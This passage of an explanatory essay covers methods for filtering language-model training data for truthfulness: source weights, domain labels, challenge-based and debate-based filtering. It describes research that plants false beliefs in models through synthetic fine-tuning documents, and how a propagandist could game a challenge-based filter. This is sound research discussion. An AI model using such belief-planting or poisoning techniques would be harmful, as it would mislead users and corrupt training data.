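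| Measure | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Files that disallow at least one AI crawler entirely | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named in the file | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Files that disallow Common Crawl's crawler, May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Sites that actively refuse ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Sites that actively refuse Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

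The difference has grown quickly. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 4.6% of the misinformation sites. By May 2025, the figures were nearly 60% and 9.2%.

Common Crawl matters most for training because so many developers use it. If its crawler obeyed every robots.txt file in the May 2025 data, it would lose almost half the reputable sites with such a file and only 3% of the misinformation sites. The ratio of reputable to misinformation sites would fall by nearly half. Misinformation sites are also more likely to have no robots.txt file, in which case a crawler can assume there are no restrictions.

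These figures describe what publishers ask for, which may differ from what developers collect. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training corpus or check whether crawlers obeyed the files. Active blocking is also more evenly spread than robots.txt restrictions, since misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot about as often as reputable sites did. Media Bias/Fact Check mainly covers English-language sources, so the pattern could differ in other languages.

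A developer could compensate by doubling the weight of the reputable sites that remain. That would restore reputable sites' share of the text but not the facts that only the missing sites had reported. Local news seems particularly exposed to this loss. The three sites that disallow the most AI crawlers, 54 each, belong to regional newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee. Some of their reporting may still reach a corpus through sites that copy or summarise it, but the developer would then be scoring those sites instead of the newspapers.

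## Dropping, downweighting and labelling text by its source

Once a developer has a reliability score for each source, they can drop text from low-scoring sources, give it less weight in training, or keep it at full weight with a label that identifies its source. Dropping and downweighting reduce the model's exposure to the true claims in that text as well as the false ones. Labelling leaves the exposure unchanged and works only if the model learns to treat sources differently.

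### What a weight does

The weighted training loss is

L = Σ w(d) × [−log p̂(d)],

where the sum runs over all documents d, w(d) is a document's weight, and p̂(d) is the probability that the model assigns to it. A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, and a weight of 0 drops the document. At a weight of 0.1, the document pulls on the model's parameters a tenth as hard as it otherwise would.

Sampling documents with probability w(d)/Σw gives an expected loss of L divided by the total weight. The total weight is constant, so the same model minimises both losses. Sampling takes less compute because training skips most of the low-weight documents, whereas scaling the loss requires processing every document in full, including those that contribute little to the total.

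Scaling the loss and sampling pages can have different effects on rare text. Suppose a myth appears on 1,000 poor pages and a true fact appears on three, all with a weight of 0.1. If the developer scales the loss, the myth keeps 100 effective exposures and the fact keeps 0.3. If the developer samples the pages, the myth still gets about 100 exposures, usually between 80 and 120, but there is a 73% chance that none of the three pages containing the fact is sampled. Effective exposures are only an approximation, since ten training steps at a weight of 0.1 may not have the same effect as one step at full weight.

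Downweighting cuts exposures to both the myth and the fact by 90%, but the loss matters more for the fact. Judging by Lu and Zhang's small models, a model may still learn the myth from the remaining 100 exposures, but three exposures were probably too few for it to learn the fact even before downweighting.

Downweighting does more good when reliable pages contradict the myth. The table adds 200 reliable pages that correct it, all at full weight.

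| Weight of the poor pages | Exposures to the myth | Exposures to corrections | False share | Exposures to the rare fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 83% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 200 | 33% | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 0 |

If the model gives whichever answer has more total weight, it stops repeating the myth once the pages' weight falls below 0.2. Dropping the pages altogether would then prevent few additional false answers, and would remove any remaining chance that the model learns the fact. But the right weight depends on how many myth pages there are for each correction.

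A developer could instead give the reliable pages a weight of 10 and leave the poor pages at 1. The false share would again be 33%, but the rare fact would keep almost all of its three exposures. If reliable text is as scarce as encyclopedic text in the Olmo 3 mix, repeating it would take very little of the training budget from other text.

This assumes that repeating a page works as well as adding new ones, which is only partly true. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe an earlier finding that models trained on invented people's biographies, each in one fixed wording, could recite them but answered almost no questions about them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false claims in a model and varied the number of distinct documents while keeping the amount of training constant. Repeating a smaller set worked well for plausible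 claims, but for one implausible claim, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 80% to 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 once. Reliable pages that share the same wording may therefore need more weight than the table suggests.

### Lowering the probability of wrong answers

Source weights apply to documents, but a developer can also train a model directly on answers. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) try to make likely falsehoods less probable so that unlikely truths can replace them. They blame many errors on an imbalance between common and rare facts. If a corpus contains "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. If it then calls Brand B's shoes red, it is fabricating a claim, because both statements in the corpus are true.

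The method starts with a model that has finished its main pretraining:

1. Ask the model questions and record its most probable answers.
2. Remove the correct answers and, for each category of question, keep the 20 wrong answers that come up most often.
3. Pair the correct answer to each question with five wrong answers drawn from that pool.
4. Train the model to prefer the correct answer in each pair, and also train it on the correct answer in the usual way.

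The preference part of the loss is called direct preference optimisation:

−log σ(β × [log(p̂(t)/p₀(t)) − log(p̂(f)/p₀(f))]).

Here t is the true answer, f is the false one, p₀ is the probability under the original model, β controls the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the true answer becomes more probable relative to the false one, compared with the original model. But a model can achieve this by just making the false answer less probable, so Liu and colleagues add the usual training loss.

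They report that one model, asked what Yungay is the capital of, ranked the correct answer 29th of 50, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. The table gives accuracy on PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure subjects.

| Model | Before training | Preference loss only | Usual loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
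| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Making common wrong answers less likely reduced all three models' accuracy on PopQA unless training also taught them the right ones. Presumably other wrong answers took their place. On a second dataset, based on the public database Wikidata, the preference loss alone raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8%, while using both losses raised it to 46.2%. On PopQA, using both losses raised the accuracy of a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19.4% to 63.4%.

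These gains depend on someone already knowing the answers. Liu and colleagues trained the models on questions and correct answers from the same benchmarks, so the scores mainly measure how well models learn facts that a developer supplies. The method could teach a model when a village rebuilt its bridge only if the date were already in a database, and it provides no way to determine which of two conflicting pages is right.

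The training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 71.8% to 66.1% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school mathematics problems. Its MMLU score barely changed, and its score on a harder mathematics test rose. Liu and colleagues do not consider the overall decline noticeable.

### Learning which label to rely on

A source label can reduce false answers only if the model learns during training which labels go with dependable text.

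In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first posted in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can produce this. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, and linked an alias to a person. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" has the tag "qwerty" and means that xyz is Cleopatra.

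In the first stage, the model trained on about 1,000 definitions with each tag, along with separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers. For example, if one of them defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so a model could predict the answers better if it learned to use only the definitions with the reliable tag.

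In the second stage, the model trained on correct definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. When the researchers asked about these aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though nobody had programmed it to. During training, the model predicted both kinds of definition about equally well, so the tag affected how much it used the definitions to answer questions, not whether it could reproduce them.

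The researchers also made the tags less consistent. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the model ignored the tags. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were correct and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a definition fitted the answers. It learned the wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than the correct ones with the unreliable tag. Labels, like weights, can therefore lead a model to learn an encyclopedia's rare error and miss a correct date on a site that is usually wrong.

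Several other results make it hard to predict what would happen in a full corpus. The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It weakened as the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update) increased. With nearly the whole dataset in each batch, the effect practically disappeared, but the model also lost much of its general accuracy. The effect also occurred only when the definition ended with the person's name. The researchers could not explain why, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one.

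In this experiment, a tag gained influence when its definitions agreed with other text in the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could also provide this kind of support. A site that repeats the knuckle myth agrees with thousands of other pages, so a model might learn to rely on it more. The model might learn to rely less on a parish council's website, because few other pages depend on what it says.

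### Labels and rare text

Allen-Zhu and Li provide earlier evidence that labels affect how much a model learns. They used invented biographies to measure knowledge in bits, and found that a model could store about 2 bits per parameter if it was trained on each fact 1,000 times, but about 1 bit if it was trained on each fact 100 times.

They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk, while keeping 100 exposures to each useful fact. The models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge. Longer training reduced the loss: with 1,000 exposures, the models stored 1.3 times less than they had with 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a special token before each useful biography required far less training. With 100 exposures, it reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures the loss disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org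 at the start of each page. The models learned without instruction that the token marked useful text.

However, the junk was not false. It was biographies of 100 million other invented people, written in the same way as the useful ones, and nothing contradicted them. They counted as junk because each person appeared so rarely, 0.2 times on average in one setting. Two pages about a village bridge look much like this junk to a model. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model focus on text whose facts recur, possibly at the expense of rare facts.

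But when the other seven-eighths consisted of biographies of just 1,000 people, repeated many times, the models learned the useful facts as well as they had with no added text. If this result holds for real corpora, deleting thousands of copies of a popular myth would free little capacity for rare facts, though it would still reduce how often the model is trained on the myth.

### Web addresses as labels

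Several groups have since added labels to real web text used for pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They did not train the model to predict the domain name. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they removed the domain names so that the model would also work without them.

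A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% across ten tasks. A standard model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. A model that skipped the cooldown and had addresses throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them, so some of what it had learned depended on the labels.

To find out what the addresses contributed, the researchers replaced each one with a random string. The score was again 56.7%. The model therefore didn't need recognisable names such as Wikipedia, only a marker showing which pages came from the same place. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that the grouping may help it organise the text without judging quality. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

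Less common addresses also contributed to the benefit. About 2% of the addresses each covered more than 100 documents, and together they accounted for 65% of the documents. Replacing the remaining addresses with "unknown" reduced the benefit, although this doesn't show that a model learns how reliable each small site is.

Later studies also found that addresses help, but their results for other labels differ. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched a standard model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and broad topic labels did not noticeably change training speed. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that model-written topic labels worked nearly as well as addresses. Their labels were more specific, such as "technology leader biography", which may explain the difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) adds some support for this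 explanation, since models trained with finer-grained quality and topic labels represented a document's topic more clearly. In the same study, no single part of an address worked as well as the whole.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and Kawata (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial text to study when labels help. They found that labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the hidden properties the label would have given. A short factual question may not provide enough context for that.

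A developer could get around this by adding a label to the question. Gao and colleagues did so with CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, after training a model on text with web addresses attached. The model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. But addresses invented to suit each task, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a science quiz, also raised the average score over the ten tasks by half a point. A site that doesn't exist has no record of accuracy, so the model was probably responding to the kind of text the name suggested.

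None of these results shows that labels reduce learned falsehoods. The only relevant benchmark in the main comparison by Gao and colleagues is TruthfulQA, where adding addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Selecting better documents or training on 50% more text raised it to 37.8%, so the addresses may have had no special effect on popular misconceptions. The researchers also trained each model only once.

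### When source cues and warnings barely matter

Fine-tuning experiments test false claims more directly, and their results are less encouraging. Slocum and colleagues used a language model to write articles, reports and textbook passages in which a false claim was true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They measured belief as the share of answers that treated the claim as true. Belief typically appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents and often survived instructions to be sceptical and arguments from another model, except when the claim was absurd.

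The researchers tested the effect of credibility by rewriting the documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to invented ones, and a third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility. These changes made no clear difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Repeating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another affected belief much more.

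Explicit warnings can fail too. *Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that models' belief in fabricated claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training on documents that carried warnings, and to 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. Keeping pages that repeat the knuckle myth and adding a note that the claim is false would therefore probably do little to stop a model from believing it.

A smaller test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and fine-tuned the model on definitions alone. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with "is" definitions than with "is not" definitions. On questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived, "is" definitions had no advantage, even though a denied identity should not have influenced these answers.

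A likely explanation is that models learn by predicting the next word. To predict a page that says "It is false that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", a model has to learn that "arthritis" tends to follow "cracking your knuckles causes". The warning changes what the sentence means but has little effect on which words come next. If someone later asks what knuckle-cracking causes and the prompt contains no warning, the model can give the false answer because of this learned association.

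### Tying a claim to a tag

A model can nevertheless learn to accept a claim only when a tag is present. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, wanted a model for safety tests that would treat any statement inside a tag as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims and put the relevant claim in a tag before each document. The model had to predict the document but not the tag.

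After this training, the model also accepted tagged claims it had never seen before. Before training, it gave answers consistent with such claims, without citing the tag as the source, on 9% of simple questions about them. This rose to 65% after training on 100 different claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, so the figures may be lower for other kinds of text.

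Whether belief stayed confined to the tag depended on the learning rate. Sutradhar and Roger tried rates of 0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024. With the false claim in the tag, all three produced the same level of belief within 64 training steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at its original level at the lowest rate but rose at the two higher rates, which a test that always included the tag would have missed.

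The tag in this experiment gave the model much more information than a source label would. It contained the claim itself, so the model could predict the document partly by copying from the tag and had less need to store the claim in its parameters. A label such as an unreliable website's address doesn't identify the false claim that follows, so the model still has to learn the claim from the page.

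### Why the results differ

The studies differed greatly in how much the labels helped models predict the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the same two tags about 1,000 times each, and a model that treated them differently could predict other training text better. The credible institutions in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues had no such record in the fine-tuning data. The model may have learned something about their reputation in pretraining, but nothing in the new documents reinforced the use of that knowledge.

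Repetition may also have hidden a weak effect. Slocum and colleagues report testing credibility only with their full set of documents, many more than most of the claims needed. If a famous name makes each document slightly more persuasive, the difference could show after 2,000 documents and disappear after 40,000.

Source labels should also be better at confining a false claim when it appears under few labels. If one propaganda site is the only source of a story, a model can predict the story by linking it to that site's address. If 1,000 sites, each with its own address, repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a general association between knuckles and arthritis predicts all of them, and the addresses add little. A single label for all low-scoring sources might work better for popular myths, but it would also attach the same warning to every true fact that appears only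 on those sites.

Fine-tuning differs from pretraining in ways that affect all of this. It starts with a model that has already learned a great deal, then concentrates on a few subjects. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half of all the documents promoted a single false claim, and none of the synthetic documents was meant to contradict it. In pretraining, a claim is a tiny part of the text and appears alongside corrections, and the model learns about the claim and its sources at the same time. A common web address can appear on thousands of pages about different subjects, so the model has far more chances to learn what usually follows it.

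Post-training may make a model less receptive to new facts, but the difference was small in the one direct comparison here. Liu and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-4B's PopQA accuracy by 24.6 percentage points before post-training and by 22.5 points after it. The concentration of false text in fine-tuning therefore seems more likely to explain the high rates of belief.

The cooldown at the end of training creates a problem for pretraining with labels. If the last 10% of training is a random sample of the corpus without labels, a myth on 1,000 pages will appear about 100 more times with no label. Downweighting those pages to 0.1 would leave the same number of exposures. A developer could use only reliable sources for the cooldown, but the model would then finish training without text from most small websites.

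The pretraining studies measured general performance with realistic labels, while the fine-tuning studies measured belief in false claims under artificial conditions. A better test would measure belief in false claims after pretraining with realistic labels. Researchers could plant the same invented claims in a pretraining corpus under addresses with good and bad records, vary the number of copies from 1 to 1,000, and then ask about the claims with no address in the prompt. They could also include true facts that appear only once or twice, on sites with little other text, to measure how many the model fails to learn because of the labels.

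## Whether an unchallenged claim is less likely to be true

Debate-based filtering is applied to each claim separately, unlike source weights and labels. Its strictest version keeps only claims that have survived a challenge, so it would drop claims that no one has challenged, such as the date a village footbridge was built.

### The argument for dropping unchallenged claims

The case for the strict rule runs as follows:

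1. People challenge false claims more often than true ones.
2. Claims that survive a challenge are more often true than claims that lose one.
3. An unchallenged claim has never faced this test.
4. A filter should therefore drop it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even though the third step is true by definition and the first two are plausible. The first step counts against the conclusion, because if false claims attract more challenges than true ones, an unchallenged claim is more likely to be true than the average claim.

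How much more likely depends on how often people challenge each kind. Let t be the share of true claims that somebody challenges and f the share of false ones. The absence of a challenge then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

(1 − t)/(1 − f).

Suppose that people challenge 90% of false claims and 20% of true ones on a widely read subject. The lack of a challenge then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.1, or 8. On a niche subject, where people challenge only 2% of false claims and 1% of true ones, it multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.

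A claim about the much-read subject usually goes unchallenged because nobody doubts it, while a claim about the niche subject goes unchallenged because nobody has checked it. The strict rule deletes both, so it discards well-settled facts about popular subjects and, on almost no evidence, nearly everything about niche ones.

A defender of the rule could still argue that surviving a challenge is better evidence than going unchallenged. The strength of that argument depends on how well disputes separate true claims from false ones. Suppose each subject has 9,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, and that 90% of the challenged true claims survive, compared with 10% of the challenged false ones. The table compares the strict rule with a milder one that drops only claims that lose a challenge.

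| Subject | Rule | True claims kept | False claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much-read | Keep only survivors | 1,620 | 90 |
| Much-read | Drop only losers | 8,820 | 190 |
| Niche | Keep only survivors | 81 | 2 |
| Niche | Drop only losers | 8,991 | 982 |

On the much-read subject, the strict rule removes 100 more false claims than the milder one, but it also removes 7,200 more true ones. The unchallenged claims it removes are more often true (98.6%) than the claims it keeps after a dispute (94.7%). For the reverse to hold, true claims would have to survive disputes more than 36 times as often as false ones. In this example, they survive nine times as often.

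On the niche subject, the surviving claims are more reliable than the others, but there are only 83 of them. The strict rule removes 980 more false claims and 8,910 more true ones than the milder rule, which is almost the same ratio of false to true claims as random deletion would remove. The milder rule removes hardly any true claims there, but it also removes only 18 of the 1,000 false ones.

### An untested rule

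Nobody appears to have formally proposed the strict rule or tested it on a training corpus. The nearest proposals use other evidence. In an online discussion, Oleg Trott suggests labelling some training text "true" or "false" and the rest "unknown". This would keep unchallenged claims in the corpus, but somebody would still have to vet the labelled text, and labels have had mixed success in controlling what models believe.

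*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested two filters for removing claims from fine-tuning text. One checked each claim against outside documents, and the other checked whether the model itself believed the claim. The second filter left more false claims in the text, as judged against those documents, but the models trained on its output wrote more factual text. The share of true claims in filtered text is therefore an imperfect guide to how truthful the trained model will be, and the same may apply to the table above.

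A developer who wanted to try the strict rule would also need a record of challenges. *Wiki-Reliability* (2021) offers part of one, a collection of Wikipedia articles, only in English, that editors marked with warnings such as "disputed content". *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) tries to identify unreliable sources from patterns of editing, partly because many smaller language editions have a short list of sources that editors have already judged, or none. A claim in one of those editions may look unchallenged only because few people edit there.

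### How long falsehoods last on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so researchers can check whether falsehoods in it were challenged. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoaxes, which were whole articles about invented people, places or events. Volunteers check 80% of new articles within an hour, in a process called patrol.

Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol and 92% within a day, but about 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

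These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly the absence of a flag suggests that an article is genuine. Editors wrongly flagged only 960 genuine articles in a period when the English edition gained about three million, and only 8% of the hoaxes got through the first day without a flag. A day without a flag therefore multiplies the odds that a new article is genuine by about 12. Another month without a flag only doubles those odds; the first day counts for more because editors are checking new articles then.

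Both estimates are too high, because the data include only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to find hoaxes that nobody had caught and ran it over Wikipedia's history. It flagged an article about Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, which had lasted six years and 11 months before an editor confirmed it was a hoax and deleted it.

Editors also seem to catch false statements in genuine articles less reliably than they catch hoax articles. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) describes an experiment in which a researcher added small errors to the biographies of famous and semi-famous philosophers. Editors corrected a third to a half of the errors within 48 hours. The median response time was two hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that on less prominent pages. Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia,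 15 years later*, repeated his experiment and got similar results.

A page can also stay uncorrected after its source has been refuted elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) reports that Wikipedia took a median of nearly four years to correct citations to retracted papers. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences and much longer in the life and health sciences. Many of the citations were on specialised pages. A filter that looked for challenges only on the page would have counted claims based on those papers as unchallenged for years. To catch them, it would need to match each retraction notice to every page that relies on the paper.

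### Silence relative to attention

The best repair is to count silence only in proportion to how many informed readers a claim has had. Suppose each informed reader has a 1% chance of challenging the claim if it is false and a 0.1% chance if it is true, and that readers act independently. If n readers have seen it and none has objected, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of

(0.999/0.99)ⁿ.

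One silent reader raises the odds that a claim is true by less than 1%, ten raise them by about 9%, and 100 multiply them by 2.5. About 230 are needed to reach the factor of 8 from the much-read subject. For the village bridge, n may be close to zero, so the lack of a challenge would barely change the estimate. The repair stops the filter from deleting the date because nobody challenged it, but it provides no new evidence that 1911 is correct.

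Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues (2008, *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content*) built a system that gave every word in an article a trust score, and they demonstrated it on the text of the English Wikipedia. When an editor revised an article but left a passage unchanged, the system treated this as implicit approval and raised the passage's score. The increase depended on the editor's reputation and on how much attention the editor had probably paid to the passage, which the system assumed was greatest near the edit. Editors could not raise a score above their own reputation or keep raising it with repeated small edits, so a high score required several people.

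The researchers tested the scores on 1,000 articles with at least 200 revisions each. Words in the bottom half of the scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of the text that editors deleted in the next revision. A low-scoring word had a 33% chance of being deleted in the next revision, compared with 1.9% for words in general. Counting how many revisions a word had survived worked less well and was easier to manipulate.

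Adler and colleagues measured whether text lasted rather than whether it was true, because judging the truth of so many statements would have taken too much work. A false statement that nobody notices also lasts. The scores also depend on the original author's reputation, so the results don't isolate the effect of a lack of challenge. The test left out articles with short histories, including those on most obscure subjects.

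Page views are a poor measure of how many informed readers a claim has had. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, Kumar and colleagues found that those with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was only −0.23. Twenty-four hoaxes each received more than 10,000 views before anyone flagged them. If every view had a 0.1% chance of leading to a flag, only about one hoax in 22,000 would survive 10,000 views, so luck could account for perhaps one of the 24. Some of the views came from automated programs, but the more likely explanation is that some hoaxes are much harder to spot than others, which the formula ignores. As time passes, the remaining unchallenged false claims are increasingly those that readers can't recognise as false, so each further reader who raises no objection is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

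Most readers also don't check what they read. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick out the hoax without searching the web. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoaxes were usually longer. A classifier that also used the author's editing history and the links between articles was right 86% of the time on the same pairs.

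Their mistakes included an article about a real radio station in the southern Philippines, which only 31% of judgments identified as genuine. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people doubted it because it was short, clumsily phrased and had no links to other articles. Genuine articles that Wikipedia's editors had wrongly flagged also had few links, a median of three compared with 12 for other genuine articles. A parish council's page could easily give the same impression, so someone who challenges an obscure claim may be objecting to how the page looks.

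A developer would have difficulty applying the repair to the open web. A crawl records the text of a page but not who read it. Forty villagers who crossed the bridge as children would be better judges of its history than 10,000 strangers, but a villager who noticed a mistake would probably ring the parish clerk. If the clerk then corrected the page, the crawl would contain the new date and no sign that anyone had disputed the old one.

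### Who takes part in a dispute

The argument's second premise, that survival is evidence of truth, depends on who takes part in the dispute. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019) examined about 230,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. The study estimated each editor's political leaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, from how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. It used the variance of these scores among an article's editors to measure how politically mixed they were.

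Articles with more mixed teams scored higher for quality. A one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of reaching a higher quality category by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other two groups. One unit is the largest increase the scale allows, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12% for political articles and by 2% or 3% for the others.

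Politically mixed teams of Wikipedia editors argued more on the pages where editors discuss changes, but with less abuse. They covered a narrower range of topics in more varied language and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. James Evans, one of the researchers, says in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that Wikipedia works because editors can appeal to shared rules, and that discussion without them could become shorter and more toxic. Much of a web corpus comes from sites with weaker rules, where surviving a dispute is probably weaker evidence that a claim is true.

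A program assigned the quality scores by using features of the text to imitate editors' grades. It picks the right one of six grades 63% of the time. An inaccurate article can have the features of a good one, so the study links disagreement to better-made articles but doesn't show that they are more accurate. The study is also observational, and people who choose to work with political opponents may simply be better editors.

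The number of participants seems to matter less than the balance between them. Among articles of the same length and number of edits, those with more editors scored lower. Some editors told Shi and colleagues that they had tried alone to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group. Such conflicts were more bitter and often ended in a ban. Disputes on the page may then stop, but only because the critic has gone. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise treats political disagreement among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength.

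Disputes can nevertheless move articles towards the scientific consensus. *Recent research* (2023), in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, summarises a study of articles on controversial subjects between 2001 and 2020. All nine articles described in the study's main text, including the one on homeopathy, moved away from fringe views. The study attributes this to early rulings on how to interpret Wikipedia's rules, which discouraged some kinds of editors and encouraged others. Opposite rulings might have allowed other claims to survive.

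### Challenges to true claims

The first premise fails when people set out to dispute something true. In 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism in 12 children. Wakefield had not disclosed that he was being paid by lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

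Training text still contains the controversy over vaccines and autism. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that 46,000 documents in Dolma, an open training corpus, support a link between the two, which is 31% of the documents it counts on the question. The shares in two other corpora are 44% and 25%. A filter that dropped every heavily challenged claim would therefore delete accurate statements about vaccine safety.

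A campaign like this also changes how the lack of a challenge affects the odds that a claim is true. If campaigners raised the share of true claims that attract challenges on the much-read subject from 20% to 95%, only 5% of true claims would go unchallenged, while the figure for false claims would still be 10%. The lack of a challenge would then halve the odds that a claim was true, whereas before the campaign it multiplied them by 8.

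A filter therefore has to look at how a dispute ended, which it can't safely judge by counting the documents on each side. In Dolma, 61% of the documents on fluoride and cancer support a link between them, and 66% of those on magnet therapy support it as a treatment for arthritis. *Diagnosing our datasets* classes both as unsupported medical claims. Many documents may also repeat a single objection, and these should count as one challenge, just as copied pages count as one source.

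The strict rule would be particularly easy to exploit, since it keeps claims that have survived a challenge and deletes those that were never challenged. A propagandist could publish a false claim on one website, a weak objection on a second and a convincing reply on a third. The filter would then keep the false claim while deleting accurate statements that nobody had questioned. This would be easiest in a data void, where nobody else is likely to join the argument.

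## Using debate between models to filter claims

People have disputed only a small share of the claims in a training corpus, but a developer can have models debate any claim. The value of the judge's verdict depends largely on what evidence the judge can check.

### The steps of a debate filter

A full pipeline would process each document as follows:

1. A model splits the text into separate claims, such as "the village rebuilt its footbridge in 1911", and adds enough context for each to make sense alone.
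2. A search program collects passages about the claim from the rest of the corpus or from a trusted collection, and removes copies.
3. One model defends the claim and another attacks it, both quoting from those passages.
4. A third model reads the exchange and estimates the probability that the claim is true.
5. The developer keeps the claim if the probability is high, downweights it if the probability is middling, and drops it if the probability is low.

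A middling probability from a judge can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Downweighting the claim may be reasonable in the first case, but in the second it penalises the claim for being obscure. A judge should therefore also report how much evidence it saw. The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gave probabilities instead of verdicts for a similar reason, so that they could express low confidence when they had learned little from a debate.

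### Two procedures called debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range, which implies a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, and the opponent points to a false one. The first debater then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

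Debate needs a final step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody reveals the coin. In their experiment, debaters looked at an image of a handwritten digit and chose a few pixels, which they couldn't fake, to reveal to a classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

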